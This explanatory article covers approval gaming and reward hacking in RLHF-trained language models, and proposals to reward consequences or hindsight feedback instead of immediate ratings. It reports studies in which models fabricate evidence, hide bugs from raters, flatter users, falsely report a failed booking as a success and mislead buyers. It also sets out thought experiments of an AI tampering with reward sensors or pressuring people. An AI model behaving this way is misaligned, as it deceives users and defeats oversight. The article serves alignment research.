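# Rewarding AI systems for observed consequences instead of immediate approval

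## What is approval gaming, and what would it mean to reward consequences instead?

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems such as chatbots partly by rewarding them. The reward often comes from people, or from models that imitate people, who judge how good an output is. A system trained this way can raise its score either by doing better work or by making the same work look better to the judge, and training rewards both alike. One proposed remedy is to delay the judgement until the consequences are known, for example by rewarding a travel assistant for a trip that went to plan or a medical adviser for a patient who recovered.

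### Rewards and ratings

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training process assigns to an action the system took. The process then adjusts the system so that actions with high numbers become more likely and actions with low numbers become less likely. For a language model, the action is a piece of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers prompt the model, rate each of its responses according to their reward signals, and update the model towards the higher-rated ones. The model doesn't need to want the reward, or even have any representation of it, for this process to work.

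In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the need for one by learning the reward from people's judgements. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. A separate neural network learned to predict those preferences, and its predictions became the reward. DeepMind (2017) reported that about 900 pieces of feedback were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Language models are trained in much the same way. A rater (the person or model whose judgement becomes a training signal) compares answers, a reward model learns to imitate the rater, and the reward model's scores become the language model's reward.

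Several steps thus separate what the developer wants from what the model receives. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward is what the developer actually wants, such as a program being correct, and establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of an ordinary rater in a hurry. The training reward is an automatic imitation of that verdict. The human reward and the training reward are both proxies, or measurable quantities used in place of what the developer wants.

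Goodhart's law says that a proxy can work well until someone optimises for it. A rating can be thought of as an answer's quality plus the rater's error. If two answers are picked at random, the higher-rated one is usually better, because most of the difference in their ratings comes from quality. But reinforcement learning searches many possible answers for those with the highest ratings, and an answer can reach the top through high quality or through a large error in its favour. Where errors are easier to produce than quality, the search tends to find errors, so ratings become a poor guide to quality among the answers that training selects.

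### Approval gaming in practice

Approval gaming is raising a rater's approval in ways that do not improve the quality the rater is trying to judge. It is a form of reward hacking, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines as gaining high reward by exploiting any mismatch between the reward and the designer's actual preferences. In approval gaming, the mismatch lies in the rater's judgement. The most familiar form is sycophancy, where a model flatters or agrees with the person it is talking to. In an early example that did not involve language, OpenAI described a robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp objects, that learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed that particular problem by adding visual cues to the scene.

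Wen and colleagues measured the effect with real raters and language models of the time, using two tasks on which they could check correctness independently. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem. The solution counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

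For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other on the general preferences between rival models expressed by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They observed that their raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so in training they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

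They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. They paid both groups more for correct verdicts. The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 items per task, without knowing which was which.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
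|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Raters made more mistakes on programs after RLHF than before, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540). The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the untrained one sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read and passed the raters' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%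 of the full set, but its layout was clear enough for the rater to find the bug.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control relevant to rewarding consequences, in which they trained the models on true correctness instead of the imitation of human judgement. Correctness went up, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it did with the imitation. The question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, since its reward didn't depend on them, and many raters marked themselves unsure.

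These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the training pipeline for the question-answering task cut passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer held enough information to settle the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Without that information, a model cannot learn to be right and a judge can reward little except plausibility. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model that could fit it and let the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only the general-preference version and did not repeat the human study. The original team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their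 paper had not mentioned the restriction.

The reply is partly convincing as a description of hurried raters, but it changes what the experiment is evidence for. The question-answering figures show only what RLHF can produce when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts, not its effect in general. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence, although the pipeline cut off about a third of the problem statements and capped the length of solutions, which may have encouraged the dense code that confused the raters. Chandna and colleagues still think it is clearly true in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already been seen in deployed products, where the feedback came from users.

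The clearest such case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

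According to OpenAI, the update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The standard evaluations before launch looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user data. The A/B test relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, whether users were pleased, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at pleasing them.

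OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In August 2025, it said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". A large developer had thus turned to a version of rewarding consequences. But the diagnosis is the company's own early assessment, not backed by an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

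In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and behave appropriately with everyone else. Simulated users are weak evidence of how common such people are, but the result shows that good average feedback does little to protect a minority who reward harmful behaviour.

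### When, what and who

In another of these simulations, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error. Delaying the rating could fix this, but a week's delay would not help if the trip was a month away and the user had not yet looked for the ticket. Showing the user the error message would expose the false report immediately.

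This example separates three choices that proposals to reward consequences tend to conflate: when the judgement is made, what the judge can observe by then, and who or what does the judging. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between foresight feedback, which a rater gives before the consequences are known and so bases on a prediction of them, and hindsight feedback, which the rater gives after seeing them. The method uses simulated consequences, so a rater can have hindsight within minutes.

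It also matters who judges the answer. The newsletter Interconnects suggested after the GPT-4o episode that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A paid annotator reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but knows no more about what happened next. A further step is to replace the person with an instrument, which leads to a true outcome reward, one computed from what happened after the action. The evidence can be a reading, a record or a later report.

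| Signal | When the judgement comes | What the judge observes | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate thumbs-up | At the end of the exchange | The answer | The user |
| Rating after use | Days or weeks later | The answer, and whatever consequences the user has noticed | The user |
| Passed unit test | Seconds later | How the program behaves on chosen inputs | Software, running checks that someone wrote |
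| Medical result after a year | A year later | A laboratory value or an entry in a patient's record | An instrument, and the staff who record the result |
| Resolved forecast | On the date the question closes | Whether the event happened, as the question defined it | A data source, or a person applying the question's rules |

The rating after use is still approval. By then the user knows more than at the end of the conversation, and will often have discovered a false claim about a booking. But the training signal is still the user's opinion, so training still rewards anything that improves the opinion without improving the result, such as preparing an excuse in advance, lowering the user's expectations, or giving advice whose bad consequences the user never connects with it. OpenAI's long-term user satisfaction belongs in this row.

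A model can't improve a unit test result or a laboratory value by being persuasive, but somebody designed that measurement, and it covers only part of what they care about. In the programming experiment, the training reward was a mechanical check with no rater involved. The check consisted of two easy tests, so the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests. Real outcomes such as profits and user numbers can also be proxies. Ngo and colleagues give hypothetical cases on a larger scale: a system rewarded for trading profits might manipulate the market, and one rewarded for building widely used software might design it to be addictive.

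The lower rows of the table also show that observing an outcome does not always require a long delay. A unit test is an outcome reward with almost no wait, which makes it easy to use in training. The medical result and the forecast provide information that no early check contains. The proposal has the most potential in these cases, but they are also where it most needs evidence. It faces three objections. First, later outcomes still reach the training process through sensors, records and reports, any of which can be wrong or corrupted. Second, a reward that arrives months after the event teaches the system little, because so many earlier actions could have produced it. Third, a system rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to tamper with the measurement, or to manipulate the events and people that determine its score.

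## Why might feedback given after the consequences be harder to game?

Liang and colleagues argue that a system can inflate a rater's expectations of the future, but has little to gain from doing so if the rater waits to see what happens. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give a different reason to wait. They argue that a system can't get far beyond the people who judge its ideas in advance.

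### Rewards from the environment

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a leading textbook on the subject. They use "prejudgement" for the usual way of rewarding language models, in which an expert judges a piece of advice, a lesson or a proposed experiment without seeing what it leads to. They worry that a rater who doesn't appreciate a good idea will give it a low rating, so the system never learns to pursue it. Approval gaming exploits the opposite error, in which an answer is rated too highly.

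One proposal is to use "grounded rewards", signals that come from the environment after the system has acted. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results. A scientific agent's reward could be based on measured carbon dioxide levels if it is trying to reduce global warming, or on tensile strength in a simulator if it is looking for a stronger material.

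Grounded rewards can also come from people. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which Silver and Sutton expect to be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. People can also report how tired they are after exercise or how painful a headache is. Silver and Sutton therefore classify judgements by whether they come before or after the consequences, not by whether a person or an instrument makes them. Their distinction is not entirely strict, since their list of possible signals includes "likes", which are often just immediate approval.

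Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, as evidence that experience can take a system past human examples. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated another 100 million by interacting with proof-checking software. It then reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies in chess and Go. These are good examples of systems outgrowing human judgement, but a proof checker and the rules of chess provide exact results almost immediately. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

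Their claim that prejudgement usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling" also seems too strong. People can often recognise a better result than they could produce. For example, the raters who taught a simulated robot to backflip only had to pick the better of two clips. The ceiling is most plausible where people can't recognise an idea's merit until someone tries it, as with a new drug or an unfamiliar business plan.

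A single signal such as step count is a poor substitute for what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton sketch a design with two levels. At the lower level, the system learns to maximise a reward built from grounded signals. In a simplified version, the reward for "improve my fitness" could be:

reward = a × (heart-rate score) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (steps taken)

At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the training process adjusts a, b and c to increase that satisfaction. (The actual proposal uses a neural network, which could select and combine signals in more complicated ways.) The wearable device supplies thousands of measurements while the user gives only an occasional opinion, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning.

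This adjustment is also Silver and Sutton's main answer on safety. They accept that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when systems pursue goals over long periods, and that systems that move away from human data may be harder to interpret. But they argue that a badly chosen reward need not be permanent, because people will express concern if the system shows signs of gaming its reward or neglecting the user's long-term wellbeing, and the reward function can change in response. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and say that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They add that the time real experience takes, as in a drug trial, could naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

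A company is now pursuing the proposal. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in the company, says it aims to build agents that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues argue that a system would find a grounded reward harder to game. Their argument covers a simpler case, in which an assistant gives advice and then leaves the user to act on it.

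They define the user's utility as the total reward the user gets from what happens after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺrᴺ

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step after the conversation, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on up to step N, the horizon. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight.

The utility depends on the state of the world, s, including facts the user can't see, such as the condition of a car's gearbox. It also depends on the user's state of mind after the conversation, z, because what people believe affects what they do. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect when the world is in state s and the user acts on state of mind z. The two values are then averages of EU over the possible states of the world:

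Foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σₛ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

The only difference is the set of probabilities. The foresight value uses b(s | z), the user's own beliefs about the world after the conversation. The hindsight value uses P(s | w), where w is the information available to a separate model of the world that doesn't take the conversation into account. (Liang and colleagues write these as expectations, which come to the same thing when there is a finite list of possible states.)

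Now suppose that the assistant changes its answer to make the car sound better. The answer changes z, which enters the foresight value in two places. It changes what the user does, and it changes how likely the user thinks a sound gearbox is. The second change raises the rating even if the user's decision stays the same or gets worse. In the hindsight value, z appears only in EU. The answer can still raise the hindsight value, but only by leading the user to act in a way that turns out better. Subtracting one formula from the other isolates the part that the assistant can gain by misleading:

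Foresight value − hindsight value = Σₛ [b(s | z) − P(s | w)] × EU(s, z)

This difference is the value the user mistakenly expects. Training on hindsight feedback removes it from the reward, whereas immediate ratings reward the assistant for increasing it.

This argument depends on the outcome being independent of what the assistant says. Real outcomes can be, because the gearbox was already sound or faulty before anyone asked about it. Liang and colleagues use simulated outcomes instead, to avoid the cost and ethical problems of letting people suffer bad advice. If a language model simulates the outcome, developers can keep it independent by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant then has no incentive to distort the simulation, even if the same model serves as both assistant and simulator. In their experiments, which the next section covers, using simulated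 outcomes improved users' results.

### A used car with a hidden fault

The two kinds of feedback can favour opposite answers. For example, suppose a buyer asks an assistant about a used car. Cars of this type have a hidden fault with probability 0.3, and the assistant doesn't know whether this one does. After a year of use, the buyer will give a sound car +10 points and a faulty one −10, and not buying is worth 0. An inspection subtracts 1 point and always finds the fault.

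The candid answer gives the 30% risk and suggests an inspection, which is worth paying for at that risk, so the buyer gets one. The cheerful answer calls the model wonderfully reliable, so the buyer still believes that the risk is only 5% and reasonably skips the inspection.

| Answer | What the buyer does | Expected rating before purchase | Expected rating after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Pays for an inspection and buys only if the car is sound | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6 |
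| Cheerful | Buys without an inspection | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 |

The cheerful answer scores 3 points higher than the candid one before purchase, but 2 points lower after a year. Five of its initial 9 points come from the buyer's false belief and disappear once the gearbox has had a year to fail.

Hindsight doesn't simply reward pessimism, because an assistant that scares the buyer away from every car produces a utility of 0, compared with 6 for the candid answer. In practice, though, the buyer may never learn that the car was fine, and may be grateful for the warning. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, too, only participants who bought an item learned whether it met their requirements.

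The example also shows that simulated outcomes can reward a misleading answer when the simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulator wrongly puts the chance of a fault at 5%. The cheerful answer then earns 9 points in simulated hindsight and the candid answer only 8.5, because most simulated inspections waste money. Because the simulator is independent of the assistant, the assistant has no incentive to introduce errors into the outcome, but the existing error still teaches it to give real buyers a false impression.

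### How long the rater has to wait

An appendix to the paper asks how much a rater loses by looking at only N steps of consequences when the effects go on indefinitely. The analysis assumes that the reward at each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, and that later rewards count for less at a constant rate γ. Under those assumptions, the difference in utility between two ways of advising the user, as it appears after N steps, is off by at most:

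ε = γᴺ⁺¹ × (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ)

The total discounted reward after step N is highest if every remaining step earns the maximum reward, and lowest if every remaining step earns the minimum. Summing the discounted rewards in these two cases gives the formula.

The theorem also assumes a "Boltzmann-rational" rater, who usually prefers the better of two outcomes but sometimes makes a mistake, with mistakes becoming less likely as the difference between the outcomes grows. If the true difference is D, a rater who could see every consequence would prefer the better outcome with probability σ(βD), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures the rater's reliability. With only N steps of hindsight (N = 0 in ordinary RLHF), the probability lies between σ(β(D − ε)) and σ(β(D + ε)). For example, if β is 1 and D is 2, a rater who could see every consequence would choose correctly 88%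 of the time. With an ε of 0.5, the figure lies between 82% and 92%. As N grows, ε shrinks towards zero and the rater's choices approach those of someone who has seen every consequence.

How quickly ε shrinks depends heavily on how much the user cares about the future. The table gives ε as a share of the largest possible difference in utility, with each step lasting one month.

| Months of hindsight | γ = 0.9 (a reward a year away counts for 28%) | γ = 0.99 (a reward a year away counts for 89%) |
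|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 12 | 25% | 88% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 54% |

These are worst cases, since most purchases have their largest effects within five years. But for a patient user and a decision with lasting effects, such as a career change, the theorem guarantees little benefit from delaying feedback by a year.

The theorem also doesn't directly address gaming. It concerns how long a Boltzmann-rational rater should wait before giving feedback. Such a rater makes random mistakes that depend only on how far apart the outcomes are, so the assistant's wording can't push those mistakes in its favour. The argument that delayed feedback is harder to game depends on the definitions of the two values and on two further conditions.

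### What has to be true for hindsight to work

Delayed feedback helps only if the problem that the answer hid shows up before the feedback is given. Suppose that only some of the faulty gearboxes fail within the year, and that the owners of the others happily report +10. If q is the share that fail in time, the cheerful answer scores an average of 10 − 6q after a year, and the candid answer scores 6. The delayed feedback therefore favours the candid answer only if more than two thirds of the faults show up in time. If none do, the cheerful answer wins by 4 points, a bigger margin than it had before the purchase. A delay that is too short to expose the problem can be worse than no delay, because the buyer's remaining doubts have gone.

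Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, where the rater gets limited information about the outcome, from oracle hindsight, where the rater gets all of it. They consider partial hindsight closer to real life.

The system must also be unable to influence how people report the outcome. Suppose the assistant sends the follow-up message after a year and persuades the owners of faulty cars that their repairs were due to normal wear, so they report 0 instead of −10. The cheerful answer now averages 7 points and again scores higher than the candid one, although the buyers are no better off.

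Liang and colleagues' model rules this out, because the assistant speaks only before the user starts acting, and from then on only the user's actions and chance change the world. Their practical method is a little less strict, because the rater sees the earlier conversation along with the simulated outcome. A persuasive excuse in that conversation, such as a warning that any car can turn out to have problems, could still raise the rating.

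The systems Silver and Sutton envision break the second condition much more thoroughly. They would act on their own over months or years, with access to the devices and people that produce their rewards. The best argument that outcome feedback is harder to game therefore applies to an adviser that has finished its work, but not to the most ambitious proposal for using outcomes, in which agents are still working when the outcome arrives.

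### The fitness tracker on the paint shaker

Byrnes (2025) criticizes this part of the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but he rejects their account of how to make such systems do what users want.

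He writes that if the reward for fitness includes steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the system could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also raise the sleep score by drugging the user, or raise the overall score by forcing the user to exercise. A system meant to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Each of these actions would raise a grounded reward measured after the fact, as the proposal requires, without giving the user what they asked for.

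Some of these cases need a system with enormous power over the user, and Byrnes offers them as thought experiments about future systems. Milder versions need very little power. For example, a fitness assistant could recommend whichever activities the tracker overcounts most. Combining several signals makes gaming harder, since a tracker in a paint shaker records steps without the matching heart rate, but it helps less against a system that can fake them all.

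In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that human feedback would catch the problem. If a system began covering the world in paperclips, it would cause people distress, detect their distress signals and shift to a different combination of rewards. Silver does not claim to have the whole answer and says the idea needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that distress and happiness signals are also measurements, and that a system could score better on them by pressuring or changing people so that they give more happiness signals.

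He then considers the two-level design, which he pictures as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that adjust the weights on a hundred real-world measurements. He argues that a clever way of choosing between combinations of those measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards dangerous behaviour in a powerful system. He admits that the paper's description is vague and that he may have misread it. He also infers his premise about every combination from examples and doesn't prove it. But Silver and Sutton don't name a combination that would avoid the problem.

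Relying on the user's satisfaction causes problems even when the system isn't powerful. If a user dislikes exercise and is happiest in weeks when the assistant asks for little, the upper level would give activity less weight and sleep more, and the lower level would then optimize for that easier goal. Heart rate and step count are real measurements, but their weights depend on the user's approval, so the design has the same weaknesses as any rating given after use.

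Silver and Sutton's footnote allows a more direct reading, in which human feedback is the system's overall objective and the grounded signals are only a means of maximising it. On that reading, the design is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback with later and better-informed ratings. Byrnes responds that the system would then gain by forcing the person to give more favourable feedback, or by changing the person so that they do.

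A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that reward hacking limits capability as well as safety, because a system that learns to write papers that only look good won't become very useful. Developers might therefore have to solve the problem before they could build anything dangerous. Byrnes replied with a simple form of hindsight feedback, in which a person has a reward button and is told not to press it until they have seen that the work succeeded and are sure they won't regret it. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one, and whether money has arrived in their bank account without understanding the business that earned it.

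Byrnes thinks this would be enough to get valuable work out of a system if it could learn from very infrequent rewards and couldn't seize the button. He doesn't think it would work for research on AI alignment, where experts have disagreed for years and wrong arguments have convinced many of them. A person who can never find out whether the research was right would still reward it for how convincing it looked, no matter how long they waited to press the button.

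## What has happened when language models were trained on consequences?

In the most direct test, Liang and colleagues trained some models on immediate feedback from simulated buyers and others on hindsight feedback. The models trained on hindsight feedback gave much better advice. Other teams have rewarded models for sales, votes, clicks or code that a programmer kept. Their results are more mixed, partly because some of those rewards don't measure what happens to the person receiving the advice.

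### Shopping with a simulated buyer

Liang and colleagues built three advice services: an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In each scenario, the assistant sees three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The buyer has one essential requirement but can't see the features, so has to ask about them. Some features are unspecified even for the assistant, which must then either admit this or guess in the buyer's favour.

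The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the buyer, simulated the outcome and gave feedback by choosing the better of two shops' assistants. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. With immediate feedback, the simulated buyer judged the assistants from the conversations alone. With partial hindsight, it also received information on whether the product it had chosen met its requirement.

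To check whether the advice was any good, Liang and colleagues also calculated a "true utility" for each scenario:

- 0 if the buyer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- (lowest price of any option that meets the requirement) / (price paid) if it does

They trained models with PPO, in which the model keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them, and with DPO, in which the model learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the online shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

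| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of buyers bought a product without the one feature they needed. In one scenario, a buyer needed an 8K television. The assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it was 8K, although its resolution was unspecified. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended an 8K set for $1,438.

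PPO, which searches more widely for high-scoring answers, did more damage than DPO under immediate feedback, as Goodhart's law would suggest. In the restaurant and course tasks, which used Llama-3-8B, as in the shop task, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

Liang and colleagues also used the small assistant model itself to simulate the outcomes. Its simulations were less accurate, but true utility under PPO still reached 0.12.

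A utility of 0.18 is not high, although in some scenarios no option met the requirement and the best possible score was 0. Partial hindsight also covers only the product the buyer chose, so the assistant could hide a better one without being penalised. One buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the assistant said that only the $950 one did. The buyer bought it, and its racks were adjustable, so the outcome gave the buyer no reason to complain. The true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81.

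### Two hundred human buyers

The simulated buyer was a fairly good stand-in for people. In a separate check on 10 scenarios, it always preferred the same shop as most of the 30 participants, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But the more important test was whether people would do better with the hindsight-trained assistant.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of 10 shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read answers the model had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

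| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share who returned the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so an A/B test on satisfaction would not have revealed the problem, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A participant's first rating correlated significantly with how well the purchase turned out for the hindsight-trained assistant, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

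The differences are large, but the effective sample is smaller than the study's 200 participants. Ten people read each pre-generated set of answers, so each model was tested on only 10 scenarios. The hindsight-trained model did consistently better across them, so the direction of the result is credible. Participants also shopped for an assigned requirement without spending their own money, and the task took about five minutes.

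### Did the benefits carry over to other tasks?

Liang and colleagues then gave unrelated tests to models trained only on shopping conversations. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 for accuracy on tasks that measure hallucination, or made-up content. The average was 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. The model refused to disclose private information at a rate of 0.62 before this training, 0.58 after training on immediate feedback and 0.71 after hindsight training. On a measure of how much answers shifted to suit the user's preferences, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the immediate-feedback model 0.700 and the hindsight model 0.667.

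These results make it less likely that the model had only memorised how to sell televisions. But immediate feedback changed most scores by only a few points, and the improvement in sycophancy was similarly small. The gains may have come from the model learning a general habit of sticking to the facts in its prompt, which would help with many hallucination tests.

### Hindsight or just better information?

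The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from waiting. The outcome was whether a product's specification sheet listed a feature, so it exposed a false claim completely and immediately. A rater who saw the sheet before the purchase could have caught the same false claim. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, so their results support giving raters better information but don't show that the information must come from a later event.

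The assistants also had no way to tamper with the outcome or with how the buyer learned of it. They were small models answering simple questions, so the results are weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave if it could tamper with either.

In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by the same group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the models from the first study while controlling what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the required feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF on immediate feedback and 67.9% afterwards. When the feature was unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

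The model still seemed able to identify the facts. To test this, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then defined a "Bullshit Index" as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between those probabilities and the model's claims to the buyer. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the beliefs (or systematically reverse them), and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. Multiple-choice answers measure belief imperfectly, but the result suggests that the model had become less likely to report what it could still identify as true.

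*Machine Bullshit* also covers paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before RLHF, buyers' true utility was 0.49 lower in cases with paltering than in otherwise similar cases. After RLHF, the difference was 0.89, the largest for any of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. Paltering is a better argument for outcome feedback than false claims are, because checking each sentence against the facts would miss it, whereas a bad purchase would reveal it. However, the study mainly compares models before and after RLHF, and those comparisons don't establish that hindsight training reduces paltering. The study also reuses the earlier models, so it isn't an independent replication.

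### Rewarding sales, votes and engagement

Liang and colleagues based the reward on whether the buyer got a suitable product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred. In a second training method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

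El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates and stories. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation and disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain over original | Misleading messages, before and after |
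|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Misleading content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote a post that put the number at 80.

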